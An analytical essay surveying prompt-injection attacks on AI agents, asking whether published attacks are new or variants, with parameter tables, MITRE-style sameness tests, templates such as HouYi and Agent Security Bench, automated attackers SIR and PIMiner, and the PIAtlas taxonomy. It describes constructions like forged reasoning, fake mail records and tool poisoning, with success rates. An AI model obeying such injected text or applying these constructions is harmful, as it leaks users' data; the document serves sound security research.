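# Are published attacks on AI agents new, or variations of a few?

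## What would make two attacks on an AI agent the same attack?

An AI agent is a language model that reads outside content and acts through tools such as email, a browser or a code shell. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text where the model will read it, and the model follows that text against the instructions of its user or developer. An injection may make a chatbot write something foolish, but an agent can use its tools to do more harm, such as sending a private file to a stranger. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of injection attacks, lists EchoLeak among the vendor-confirmed cases. That attack extracted data from the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot without the victim clicking anything.

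The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and the literature has grown fast. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 78 papers on attacks and defenses up to October 2025, of which 37 describe attacks. Authors often present their attack as new, but whether it is new depends on what counts as the same attack. If two attacks are the same, a developer can learn something about the second by testing against the first, and a defense built for the first may also work against the second.

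### How an agent reads its context

Everything a model is given during a task is in its context, the text that the surrounding software assembles before each step. The context begins with the developer's system prompt, which sets out the agent's role and usually describes the available tools. The user's message comes next. The model then either answers or calls a tool, such as an inbox search. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model reads the whole context again before choosing its next step. Some agents also fetch passages from a document store or load notes from earlier sessions, which developers call memory. Wang and colleagues stress that all these inputs, trusted or not, end up in the same context.

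An inbox search can mix trusted and untrusted data within each message it returns. In an example from *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the tool returns each message as a record with an identifier, a sender, a subject and a body. The mail service fills in the identifier and the sender, but whoever wrote the email controls the subject and the body. The model receives all of it as text, with brackets and quotation marks to separate the fields.

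Other markers label which parts of the text came from the system, the user or a tool. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes these markers as the only separation, since nothing in the model's architecture keeps the parts apart. A database, by contrast, can receive a query and a visitor's input separately, so that it never interprets the input as a command. This is the proper fix for SQL injection, the classic attack on websites' databases. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because they predict the next token, a fragment of text, from all the tokens so far without distinguishing instructions from data.

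Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the distinction inside the models. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role markers and trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activations which marker enclosed a passage. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the marker's effect on the activations. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% on average as "reasoning". They scored 83% with every marker removed, and 85% again with the entire conversation relabeled as user text. The label therefore hardly affected the score, which depended on how the text sounded. These scores come from one conversation on one model, gpt-oss-20b, but the researchers found the same pattern in others.

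Telling the model to ignore all instructions in tool results would not solve the problem. *RAISED* (2026) notes that such instructions are often legitimate. For example, a website may ask the agent to enter a code from the user's inbox, and an agent that refuses cannot finish the task.

### Injection, jailbreak and poisoning

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker writes the user's message. In an indirect one, the attacker puts text in content that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses "prompt injection" only for attacks by a third party who is neither the user nor the AI, which excludes the direct kind, while Damianakis and Psounis count both. The indirect kind matters more for agents because the victim is usually the user.

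A jailbreak attacks the model's safety training to get content that the developer trained the model to refuse. It doesn't require an application or another party's instructions to override. An injection always overrides somebody's instructions, but the requested action can be harmless in itself, as when a translation tool is made to write code instead. The two overlap when injected text contains a request for forbidden content. Injections against agents are hard to stop partly because the harmful action, such as emailing a document, is one that safety training wouldn't forbid and the user might ordinarily request.

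Agent poisoning means planting attacker content in something an agent later relies on: its memory, a document store, a tool description or a skill file (a saved set of directions for some kind of task). The term refers to where the attacker puts the text, while "injection" refers to the model reading and obeying it. One attack can therefore be both, and two papers can report much the same attack under different names.

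### Five parameters of an attack

Suppose an assistant can read a user's mailbox and files, and the user asks for a summary of the day's mail. An attacker has sent one of the messages, with an instruction in its body to send the notes of the last meeting to an address outside the company, and the assistant does so. Damianakis and Psounis use nearly this case as their running example. An attacker can vary five parameters of this attack.

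| Parameter | In the example | A different setting | Likely claim of novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery: the route to the model | Body of an email | Calendar invitation, shared document or tool description | A new attack surface |
| Construction: how the text wins compliance | Plain command | Forged system notice, or an appeal to a manager's authority | A new technique |
| Request: what the attacker wants | Send the notes to an outsider | Delete the notes, or falsify the summary | A new threat |
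| Persistence: when the attack acts | At once | Saved to memory, acts in a later session | Memory poisoning |
| Search method: how the attacker found the text | By hand | By another model or by numerical optimization | A new attack algorithm |

Each row could be the basis for a paper, and the papers would look quite different from one another. In the first row, the same text reaches the agent through a different channel. In the last, the delivery and the request stay the same, and the paper's contribution is the way the attacker develops the attack.

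Damianakis and Psounis separate construction from delivery, goal and search method in much this way, but they treat an attack that survives in memory as one more delivery channel. Persistence arguably deserves its own row. Deleting the email removes an attack that acts at once. But if the assistant has saved the instruction to its memory, it can still send the notes outside the company next week, after the email is gone, in a session whose records contain no hostile message.

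Which attacks a survey groups together depends on the parameter it sorts by. Wang and colleagues divide their 37 attack papers first by how the attacker produced the text; 23 rely on manual design or similar rules of thumb and 14 on automated search. This scheme separates two nearly identical emails to the same assistant if a person wrote one and an algorithm found the other, whereas Damianakis and Psounis would group them together.

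The parameters are also not perfectly independent. An attack can persist only if it has a route into something the agent stores. Numerical optimization often produces gibberish that no person would have written, so changing the search method tends to change the construction too.

### Three tests of sameness

Security catalogs have dealt with this problem for years. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of the kinds of flaw that make software vulnerable. The *CWE Glossary* sorts them by level of abstraction. Pillars, such as "incorrect calculation", are the broadest, followed by classes, bases and variants. A base weakness is specific enough to infer how to detect and prevent it, and a variant is tied to a particular language or technology. Another MITRE catalog, ATT&CK, records what attackers do. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* define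 a technique as how an attacker achieves a goal and a procedure as one specific implementation of a technique. For example, dumping credentials is a technique, and an intruder's use of a particular scripting tool to dump them from a particular process is a procedure.

MITRE's (2020) design document for ATT&CK also has a rule for classifying new behaviors. A behavior probably belongs under an existing technique if it is not conceptually different in how attackers carry it out or how defenders counter it. For example, malformed input can reach a database through SQL injection in many ways, but the means of detecting and preventing it do not differ fundamentally, so MITRE treated SQL injection as a detail of the technique "Exploit Public-Facing Application". Under the same rule, a great many injection papers would be classified as procedures rather than new techniques.

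Carried over to AI agents, and with one addition, this practice gives three tests:

1. Do the two attacks exploit the same property of the system?
2. Does success with one predict success with the other?
3. Does the same defense stop both?

The second is the addition, and it matters more for models than for databases because a model may comply with an injection on some attempts and not on others. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's request. Two attacks that look closely related can have very different rates.

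Two versions of the meeting-notes email might differ only in construction. The first contains a fake command from the user. The second adds a passage that imitates the model's private reasoning and concludes that sending the notes is allowed. Ye and colleagues ran this comparison with a web page in place of the email and a file of secrets in place of the notes. The fake command alone succeeded in 0–2% of attempts on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it reached 26%. With the forged reasoning added, success rose to between 56% and 70%. Most of the effect came from the style of the forged reasoning. When the researchers had another model rephrase such forgeries to keep the argument but remove the style, success fell from 61% to 10%.

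By the first test these are the same attack, because both exploit a model's tendency to judge the source of a text by how it sounds. By the second they are different, because a developer who had measured 1% with the plain version could not have used that result to predict how well the other would work. The same study found a better predictor in a classifier's measure of confusion about the text's source. Over 1,000 attempts to extract data, success rose from 2% where the classifier found the least confusion to 70% where it found the most. A developer can therefore forecast success by measuring the shared property, but not just by knowing that two attacks share it.

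The result of the third test depends on which defense is used. Training a model to recognize fake user commands may stop the first email and miss the second. A control on outgoing data does not depend on how the email was worded. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes one such control, Safe Url, which detects when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party and then either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer. A similar check on outgoing mail would treat both emails alike.

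The tests also disagree, in a different way, about another pair of emails. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the notes to Alice at the address in her latest message. The attacker's email contains punctuation that imitates the end of one mail record and the start of another, so the model reads an extra message that appears to come from Alice and includes the attacker's address. The email gives no instructions. The assistant does what the user asked, and the notes go to the attacker. Choi and colleagues call this agent data injection. They argue that it exploits a separate flaw because the model mistakes untrusted data for trusted data, whereas in an ordinary injection it mistakes untrusted data for an instruction. Their measurements support the distinction on the third test, since data injection succeeded in up to 50% of attempts against agent defenses that held the success rate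 of ordinary injections to between 0% and 0.7%.

Yet the delivery and the damage are the same as before, and a check that showed the user the outgoing address might catch either attack. Even the first test is open to dispute. Damianakis and Psounis have a class for text that pretends to come from a trusted source, and it already includes fake data fields. Data injection is a variation if the property is "the model cannot verify where text came from", but something else if the property is "the model obeys commands in data".

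### The strong and weak parametric views

Under the parametric view, most published attacks are different settings of a few parameters, not separate inventions. The strong form of this view extends it to almost all attacks. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) came close to the strong form early on, describing "endless variations" on one basic idea and tracing them to the old mistake of mixing data with commands. Damianakis and Psounis, who sort all constructions into six classes, call tool poisoning, memory poisoning and injection between agents "new channels carrying familiar constructions".

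The weak form is that most constructions recur, but some parameters matter greatly. The results on forged reasoning suggest this, since changing only the construction turned a nearly harmless attack into one that usually worked. Damianakis and Psounis themselves found that delivery was decisive in many of the real incidents they examined. The construction was ordinary, and the trick was in how the text reached the model or stayed hidden from people. OpenAI's view of attacks that resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people, is compatible with the weak form. It does not treat these attacks as an entirely new class, but it concludes that filtering inputs is no longer enough. One such email, disguised as a routine follow-up on a company restructuring, worked in half of the tests.

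The view that agents bring new kinds of vulnerability opposes both forms. Data injection supports this view, and so does evidence from *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026), which disputes the usual definition of an injection as an instruction embedded in data. Its test emails come in pairs that share the same professional text, differ in a single clause, and contain none of the override language that detectors look for. Detectors could barely tell the paired emails apart. One of them, Prompt Guard 2, scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. If nothing in an email looks like an attack, and whether to act on it depends on what the user has authorized, then the model's error is misjudging the situation, and perfectly separating instructions from data would not obviously prevent it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) similarly argues that a realistic policy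 has to find the instructions inside the data and then decide which of them the agent should follow.

MITRE's catalog is compatible with this view. Its *CWE-1427* entry treats prompt injection as a single base weakness, a child of command injection, which seems to match the strong parametric view. But according to a note in the entry, indirect injection and jailbreaking may have a different root cause and need a different entry. The prompt injection that agents face is mostly indirect.

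Much of the disagreement is about how broadly to define "the same property". If the property is the absence of any enforced boundary between sources in the context, nearly every attack described so far shares it, and the strong view holds largely because the definition is so broad. The CWE sets a stricter standard for a base weakness, whose description must be specific enough to suggest a remedy. By that standard, data injection has a reasonable claim to its own entry, because it still works after the remedy for ordinary injection is applied. The meeting-notes attack has almost no claim to a separate entry when it arrives as a calendar invitation instead of an email.

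## Can published attacks be written as settings of one template?

If published attacks differ only in a few parameters, filling in the blanks of one template should reproduce them. Researchers began trying this in 2023, when the usual target was a single-purpose application, such as a spam filter or résumé screener, that had no tools an attacker could misuse.

### An attack as a function

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, which they presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2024, model an application as a target task with an instruction sᵗ and data xᵗ. The application joins the two and sends them to a model f, which returns f(sᵗ ⊕ xᵗ), where ⊕ means joining strings of text. In a résumé screener, sᵗ asks whether the applicant has enough experience and xᵗ is the text of the résumé. The attacker can change only the data.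 The aim is to make the model perform an injected task, which has its own instruction sᵉ and data xᵉ. An attack is a function A that turns these ingredients into compromised data:

x̃ = A(xᵗ, sᵉ, xᵉ)

The application then sends sᵗ ⊕ x̃ to the model without detecting the attack. This formula alone explains almost nothing about how attacks work, since A could be any function. The special cases are more informative. Each appends the injected task to the honest data, and they differ in what goes between the two. Here c is a special character such as a line break, i is a sentence telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, and r is a fake answer to the target task.

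| Attack | Compromised data x̃ | Average score on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | xᵗ ⊕ sᵉ ⊕ xᵉ | 0.62 |
| Escape characters | xᵗ ⊕ c ⊕ sᵉ ⊕ xᵉ | 0.66 |
| Context ignoring | xᵗ ⊕ i ⊕ sᵉ ⊕ xᵉ | 0.65 |
| Fake completion | xᵗ ⊕ r ⊕ sᵉ ⊕ xᵉ | 0.70 |
| Combined | xᵗ ⊕ c ⊕ r ⊕ c ⊕ i ⊕ sᵉ ⊕ xᵉ | about 0.75 |

The first four attacks were already known. Liu and colleagues made the fifth by combining all the optional parts, so the template produced a new, stronger attack.

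Each score is the model's average performance on the injected task across 49 pairings of seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarization, so it is not quite an attack success rate. GPT-4 averaged only about 0.76 when given the same tasks directly, so the combined attack almost reached the highest score that could be expected. But the naive attack, which uses none of the published tricks, scored 0.62, and all the tricks together added about 0.13. Most of the success came from the model's tendency to follow any instruction it found in the data.

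### HouYi's three components

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, divided the attacker's text differently. They had tried three known patterns (a direct command, escape characters and context ignoring) on ten commercial applications and partly succeeded on only two. The clearest successes were on chatbots, which are meant to answer whatever the user types. In other applications, the model tended to treat the attacker's text as material to analyze.

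The HouYi tool builds each injection from three components. The framework component resembles ordinary input, so that the application behaves normally. The separator then leads the model to treat the earlier context as finished, for example by changing language or saying that the previous task is over. The disruptor contains the attacker's request. HouYi succeeded against 31 of 36 applications, and ten vendors confirmed the findings.

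HouYi's search procedure replaces the framework and separator after a failure, but keeps both and tries a new disruptor after a success. This makes sense only if a construction that works for one request will usually work for others. The split between construction and request isn't exact, because the disruptor also includes tricks for getting the output onto the screen, such as demanding a short answer or a particular format. Damianakis and Psounis count these tricks as construction and leave the request itself outside their scheme.

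The two 2023 papers assume opposite attackers. HouYi's attacker is the application's own user, and its threat model excludes poisoned outside content. In the formal model of Liu, Jia and colleagues, the attacker can alter only outside content. Yet both papers list escape characters and context ignoring among existing attack patterns. The same constructions were used in both direct and indirect injection, which is early evidence that an attack's construction and its delivery can vary separately.

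HouYi's components have been used beyond the applications it was built for. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) used them in a genetic algorithm, which mixes parts of different prompts, makes small random changes and keeps the variants that work.

### One notation for injection, poisoning and backdoors

Neither template has a place for memory or tools. Agent Security Bench, which Zhang, Huang and colleagues presented in 2025, adds them. In simplified form, it treats an agent's action as

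a = F(p, q, o, T, m)

where p is the system prompt, q the user's query, o the results of tool calls, T the list of available tools and m whatever the agent retrieves from memory. The attacker's goal is always to maximize the probability that a is an action of the attacker's choosing. A direct injection changes q, and an indirect one changes o. Memory poisoning changes the store from which m is drawn. The benchmark's backdoor attack needs two changes: the attacker plants a worked example with a hidden trigger in p, and the bad behavior appears when the trigger turns up in q.

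In this notation, delivery is the choice of which argument contains the attack. The benchmark places the five constructions from the table above in both q and o. It is weak on realism, and Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) object in *INFUSE* that it runs attacks in scripted scaffolds instead of giving the agent a real command shell.

### Six attacks in five parameters

A harder test is to take attacks that their authors presented as distinct and fill in all five parameters for each. Fake completion is the simplest of the six below. The other five are:

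- MCP tool poisoning, which the security company Invariant Labs described in 2025. The attacker hides instructions in the description of a tool offered through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools.
- MINJA (Dong and colleagues, 2025), in which the attacker is an ordinary user of a shared agent and sends queries that lead it to save misleading records in its own memory.
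- AgentPoison (Chen and colleagues, 2024), in which the attacker plants records in a memory or document store and optimizes a trigger phrase that makes the agent retrieve them.
- EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot.
- The self-spreading email of Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes the AI Worm*, which leads an email assistant to copy the attacker's text into the messages it sends.

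The baseline is the meeting-notes attack, in which a plain command, written by hand in an email, makes the agent immediately send private notes to an outsider. Italics mark cells that differ from this baseline, and daggers mark cells that fit their columns badly.

| Attack | Delivery | Construction | Request | Persistence | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake completion | Any text the application processes | *Pretend answer, then a command* | Any | At once | By hand |
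| MCP tool poisoning | *Tool description* | *Command posing as directions for using the tool* | Pass on private data | *Every session that loads the tool* † | By hand |
| MINJA | *Attacker's queries, which the agent saves* † | *Chain of plausible reasoning steps* | *Act on the wrong record* | *Later, in another user's session* | By hand |
| AgentPoison | *Planted records, plus a trigger in the query* † | *Examples of past tasks that end in the attacker's action* | *Harmful action chosen in advance* | *Whenever the trigger appears* | *Numerical optimization of the trigger* † |
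| EchoLeak | Email | *Written as if for the human recipient* | Pass on private data † | *When a later question retrieves the email* | By hand |
| Self-spreading email | Email | *Text that the model is led to repeat* | *Copy the text into outgoing mail* † | *Stored with the user's mail, then with other people's* | By hand |

Fake completion differs from the baseline in one cell and leaves two others unspecified. It is more a setting of one parameter than a complete attack, and it could be used within several of the other attacks. EchoLeak differs in two cells and tool poisoning in three. On this count, they are close variations of the meeting-notes email, however different the incidents looked to the people who fixed them.

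Delivery was meant to be a single value, but for AgentPoison and MINJA, marked with daggers, it is a sequence of events. AgentPoison's text has to be in the store and be retrieved at the right moment, and its numerical search optimizes the retrieval. In an ordinary injection, an optimized suffix is meant to make the agent comply, so "numerical optimization" refers to two different things. In MINJA, the agent itself writes the harmful record, so the attacker never accesses the memory directly.

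The remaining daggers have separate causes. Tool poisoning lasts as long as the tool stays connected, even though the agent has stored nothing. EchoLeak's request succeeds only because the surrounding software loads an outside link without the user clicking it, and a different product might have blocked the same request. In the self-spreading email, the request includes the attack's next delivery, so the two columns aren't independent.

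The template can still fit these attacks with small changes. A sixth parameter for retrieval would fix the AgentPoison row, and a loop would handle the self-spreading email. But each change is needed because the attack has a feature the earlier template lacked.

Other papers match much more closely. In Wang and colleagues' survey table, four of the 37 attack papers describe attacks on an automated reviewer that aim to falsify its score. Two of these also hide their text from human readers inside something visual. The survey still puts them in different groups because it sorts by search method.

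### Tools that assemble attacks

Red-team tools, which developers use to test their own systems by attacking them, build attacks by combining settings. In Microsoft's PyRIT, a tester sets the target and the objective separately and can chain together "converters" that rewrite the prompt, for instance by translating or encoding it. In promptfoo, a "plugin" generates test inputs for a kind of risk, a "strategy" applies an attack technique to them, and the tester chooses which to combine. An earlier research system, h4rm3l (Doumbouya and colleagues, 2024), went further and represented each jailbreak as a short program of text transformations, so a computer could search through possible programs.

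INFUSE applies this approach to agents that work in a command shell. Nguyen and colleagues define each attack by a payload template, the surfaces on which it can appear (such as file contents or terminal output), a position on that surface and a sign of success that a program can check. The benchmark has 56 attacks and 40 ordinary tasks, so there are up to 2,240 combinations per model. A combination runs only if the task exposes a compatible surface. This restriction is modest, but it means that not every request can arrive by every route.

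However, the 56 templates cover a wider range of harms than of techniques. They vary most in their requests, which range from stealing credentials to loosening file permissions or installing a compromised package. Fifty of them append the attacker's text to existing content, five put it first and one replaces the content. The engine can also insert text in the middle, but none of the released templates does. Construction has no field of its own, since the researchers wrote the wording into each template by hand.

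### Do automated attackers invent or recombine?

Two systems from 2026 automate part of an attack researcher's work, which makes it possible to ask where their improvements come from.

The first is *SIR* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It attacks agents that operate a desktop computer, through a comment on a forum page that the agent reads during its task. SIR starts with a shared library of eleven principles written in plain language. Seven concern content, such as presenting the harmful step as a prerequisite, and four concern delivery, such as matching the tone of the surrounding posts. For each task, a model usually picks two to four principles and writes an injection that applies them. When an attack fails, the same model diagnoses the failure and proposes a new principle for the library. An attack counts as successful only if the agent completes both the attacker's goal and the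 user's task.

Xiong and colleagues compared three versions on the same 50 cases:

| Agent under attack | Fixed, hand-written text | Recombined starting principles | With newly found principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% | 34% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 28% |

Recombination raised the success rate by 6 to 18 percentage points, and the new principles raised it by a further 14 to 20. The first gain is hard to interpret because recombination allowed up to ten different texts per case, which gives more chances for one to work even if combining principles doesn't matter. The second comparison is fairer because both versions had ten attempts. In a separate test, on a task not used to discover the principles, each version had one attempt, and the new principles still raised success from 28% to 48% on Opus 4.6 and from 6% to 26% on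 Gemini. With 50 cases, the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but it appears on every model.

This is evidence for invention only if the new principles are really new. The most successful one that SIR found on Opus 4.6 and carried to other models, "error corroboration", is recognizably a variation on "error recovery", one of the original eleven. Error recovery presents the attacker's action as the fix for a plausible error. In error corroboration, the injection predicts an error that the agent will actually meet and offers the attacker's action as the remedy. When the prediction comes true, the agent has a reason to trust a source it first doubted. That is a real refinement, and adding it alone raised success on Gemini from 8% to 18%.

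*Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes PIMiner, a system that starts with no strategies and builds its library from successful attacks. After each round, a model sorts every success by whether it fits an existing strategy, fits one but widens its scope, or uses a mechanism that no existing strategy describes. Only the last kind gets a new entry. Using a known mechanism with a new tool or on a new surface counts as widening, which is close to MITRE's rule for its attack catalog. Each strategy's file must also explain how it differs from sibling strategies.

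PIMiner found seven strategies after training on two benchmarks and four models. Two of them account for about 80% of the recorded successes. One invents a procedure that the agent must supposedly complete before continuing, and the other forges a message from the user. The remaining five have one to eight examples each. One of these five places the attacker's content in a data field the user has asked for, much like the data injection of Choi and colleagues, and PIMiner recorded it as a separate strategy.

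Most of the improvement seems to come from remembering what worked. The strategy library, together with notes on earlier cases in the same test, raised average success by 18 to 20 points over an attacker that remembered only the current case. Wang, Yin and colleagues say that the strategies derive from attack primitives already published.

So SIR appears to gain mostly from new principles and PIMiner from reusing old ones. Their prompts explain part of the difference. SIR's model must propose three to five new strategies, each with a mechanism distinct from everything in the library, while PIMiner's model is instructed to prefer an existing strategy wherever one fits. These instructions will tend to make SIR's model report novelty and PIMiner's report variation. Like SIR's model, human authors have an incentive to report novelty.

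### What the templates rule out and predict

A template that fits every possible attack would explain nothing, so it matters which attacks these templates exclude. The 2023 formalism defines an attack as making the model perform the injected task *instead of* the target task. SIR counts only attacks in which the agent does both, so taken literally, the definition excludes every success in SIR. In INFUSE, GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, while a judging model found it compromised in 26.3%. Data injection doesn't fit the definition well either, since it contains no injected instruction.

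Changing "instead of" to "instead of or as well as" would solve the first problem. Agent Security Bench avoids both problems by checking only whether the agent takes the attacker's chosen action. But its function allows a change to almost any input, so it excludes little except attacks on the model's weights. The function is useful for organizing experiments, but the fact that an attack fits it is not evidence that the attack is old.

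A more demanding test is whether the parameters behave independently, as HouYi's procedure assumes. They roughly did in the single-purpose applications of 2023. Liu, Jia and colleagues ran the combined attack on ten models, and its average score stayed between 0.59 and 0.64 whichever of the seven tasks the user had set. Scores varied more with the injected task, from 0.34 for summarization to 0.89 for sentiment analysis. Much of that spread reflects how hard the tasks are. When the researchers instead compared each response with the model's answer to the same request made directly, the range narrowed to 0.67 to 0.90.

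A small change of setting could decide whether a defense worked. One detector in the study tells the model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the key is missing from the output, the detector treats the text as an attack. With sentiment analysis as the injected task, the detector caught every escape-character attack. When the user's task was grammar correction, it missed 53% of naive attacks, 76% of context-ignoring attacks and 86% of fake completions. The escape-character attack differs from the naive one by a single special character. The template describes that difference exactly but doesn't show how much it affects detection.

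The assumption of independence looks weaker for agents. PIMiner's second most common strategy, the forged user message, had 18 of its 29 successes on one small model, GPT-5-nano. Another strategy, which imitates somebody the agent already trusts, succeeded only on Claude Sonnet 4.5. PIMiner's files record these limits and the conditions under which each strategy has failed, and a separate model uses part of this record to choose strategies for new cases. Recording limits and failures makes the library more testable than a formula, because an entry can turn out to be wrong.

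INFUSE is the most direct test because it held the whole template fixed. Nguyen and colleagues took combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded in a simple shell-based agent and replayed them in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 of 456 (22.4%) succeeded again. Some of the drop probably comes from selecting combinations that had worked once, since not all of them would work again even in the original agent. Still, the delivery, construction, request and model were the same. The main change was the software around the model, which none of the five parameters describes.

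## How many kinds of attack do the taxonomies find?

A template can show that one attack is a variation of another. A taxonomy has to do this for every published attack by placing each one in a fixed list of categories, so the number of categories is a count of kinds. The most thorough attempt so far, PIAtlas by Damianakis and Psounis, has six categories, but it covers only construction, one of the five parameters.

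### Six decisions and six classes

Damianakis and Psounis start their taxonomy from the model rather than by collecting known attacks and grouping similar ones. They hold the attacker's request fixed (for example, to send the meeting notes to an outsider) and ask what else in the text an attacker could change to make the model comply.

They describe six decisions that a model makes about an instruction in its context. The model works out what the text says and who it comes from, and decides whether it takes priority over earlier instructions. It also decides whether there is a good reason to comply, whether the request suits its role and setting, and what form the reply should take. Each decision depends on a different part of the text. An attacker can change any one part and leave the rest alone, so each part defines a class of attack.

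| Class | What the attacker changes | In the meeting-notes email | Share of benchmark templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | An order to drop earlier instructions | 99.2% |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | A label that imitates a system message | 35.3% |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | A claim to be the administrator | 29.5% |
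| Scenario framing | The situation | A role without rules for the model to play | 13.6% |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | A demand that the reply open with agreement | 8.4% |
| Obfuscation | How legible the text is | The command in encoded form | 5.4% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because the classes apply to pieces of text, and one attack can contain pieces from several classes. For example, an encoded command under a fake system label combines obfuscation with structural spoofing.

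The six classes divide into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. For example, the social engineering technique "authority claim" has sub-techniques such as posing as an insider and citing professional credentials. Damianakis and Psounis consider some of the technique lists complete. They expect no output coercion techniques beyond the current three, for instance, because a response has only so many parts to constrain. They leave the lists for instruction manipulation and social engineering open because attackers can always think of new ways to persuade. The number of techniques will therefore probably grow, but they expect the number of classes to be more stable.

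The count of six is still approximate. The decisions are a simplified account of how models behave, and nobody has shown that a model makes six separate ones. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that five classes would also make sense, with social engineering and scenario framing merged.

### What would make it five or seven

They set four conditions for adding a class:

1. It works through a mechanism that no existing class covers.
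2. It cannot be described as a technique of an existing class without changing that mechanism.
3. It recurs in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents.
4. It calls for its own kind of defense.

Two classes merge if models turn out to make both decisions as a single decision, or if every technique in one class fits into the other without changing how the technique works.

The conditions on mechanism and defense resemble two of the earlier tests of sameness. No condition in the list requires that success with one attack predict success with another, and Damianakis and Psounis accept that the same forgery may work on one model and fail on another. Two attacks in one class can therefore carry very different risks.

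Some evidence supports merging two of PIAtlas's categories, at least for forged user messages. PIAtlas treats a forged user message as structural spoofing if it carries a user label, and as social engineering if it has no label and only sounds like the user. Ye and colleagues found that a model's internal representation of where text came from depended mostly on how the text sounded, whatever the label. If that holds generally, models may process both kinds of forgery in the same way.

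A seventh class would be hard to notice. Every injection contains an instruction, according to PIAtlas, so any text that passes no other class's test goes into instruction manipulation. An annotator following the rules would record even a new construction as a plain command. The same assumption explains why the class covers 99.2% of the templates, and we can learn little from that figure about how those attacks work.

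One group of attacks may already qualify as a seventh class. The AgentPI benchmark of Wang and colleagues includes attacks that use false data to change a value the agent passes to a tool, or an invented fact to send the agent down the wrong branch of a conditional task. Damianakis and Psounis place these mainly under social engineering, as a "false premise". But the attacker may not need to persuade the agent of anything if the agent is following the user's instruction with bad data, as in the data injection of Choi and colleagues. Data injection got past defenses that stopped ordinary injections, so such attacks could meet the conditions on mechanism and defense.

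### Matching 44 earlier schemes

To check whether six classes are enough, Damianakis and Psounis built a crosswalk, a table that matches the categories of one classification scheme to those of another. They took 1,488 categories from 44 taxonomies, standards and label schemes, the oldest from 2022, and found none that required a seventh class. They matched 779 to at least one of the six classes. The other 709 describe things such as the attacker's goal or the route the text takes, rather than how the attack is constructed.

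This is good evidence that the taxonomy isn't missing any large family of known constructions. Dozens of teams named these categories for their own purposes, most of them before PIAtlas existed. But a match can be loose. The crosswalk assigns one scheme's "mixed technique" category to all six classes. Damianakis and Psounis also did the matching themselves, and they could put a category that fit poorly under instruction manipulation if it concerned wording, or outside the taxonomy if it didn't. They describe the result as evidence rather than proof.

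The 709 unmatched categories make up 48% of the total, so almost half of the distinctions that researchers thought worth naming have nothing to do with how an attack is constructed. Because the six classes leave these categories out, they cannot be a count of all the kinds of attack.

Damianakis and Psounis regard tool poisoning, memory poisoning and injection between agents as familiar constructions in new channels. Their finding that the constructions are familiar could have turned out false if the new channels had required wording that no class covered. But the decision not to count the channels as new kinds of attack is about scope. PIAtlas excludes delivery before classification begins, so a new channel can never produce a new class, however much it adds to what an attacker can do.

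The distinction between delivery and obfuscation can be fine. White text on a white page and invisible Unicode characters are both hidden from a person looking at the page. The white text counts as delivery because the model receives ordinary characters, while the invisible Unicode counts as obfuscation because the characters themselves are unusual.

The number of kinds varies widely even among schemes that deal with construction. The formal model of Liu, Jia and colleagues has five attacks, while the HackAPrompt competition paper of 2023 lists 29 techniques. Zeng and colleagues (2024) drew 40 persuasion techniques from social science, all of which fall within a single PIAtlas class, social engineering. According to Damianakis and Psounis, no two of the schemes they compared divide construction in the same way.

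### How many classes one attack uses

Damianakis and Psounis also applied the classes to the text of attacks. They merged twenty public datasets containing 868,374 records, 48.8% of which were exact duplicates. One family of datasets had 321,888 rows but only 4,190 distinct instructions. They then separated each attack's reusable wording from its specific request where they could, which gave them 4,663 templates from thirteen benchmarks. Claude Opus 5.5 labeled the templates and quoted the words that supported each label.

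The median template uses two classes and three techniques. About 77% of templates use one or two classes, and none uses more than five. Judging by these figures, most benchmark attacks use very few mechanisms each.

Agent Security Bench accounts for part of this result. It supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 templates by putting the same five constructions around 400 tool names, and each of those templates uses at most two classes. Without them, the share of templates that use one or two classes drops from 77% to about 59%. In a sample from an email-attack competition, where people were trying to beat live defenses, the share was only 23%.

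The same labels give different counts depending on whether a new combination is considered a new kind of attack. The benchmark templates contain six classes, 41 combinations of classes and 631 combinations of techniques.

Some of the 631 combinations are probably labeling noise. To check the labels, the paper's first author labeled 300 records without seeing the model's answers. The two sets of labels matched on the full set of classes for 87% of the records, but on the full set of techniques for only 56%, so conclusions about classes are safer than conclusions about techniques. There was no second annotator, and the check therefore doesn't show whether someone who hadn't helped write the rules would apply them the same way.

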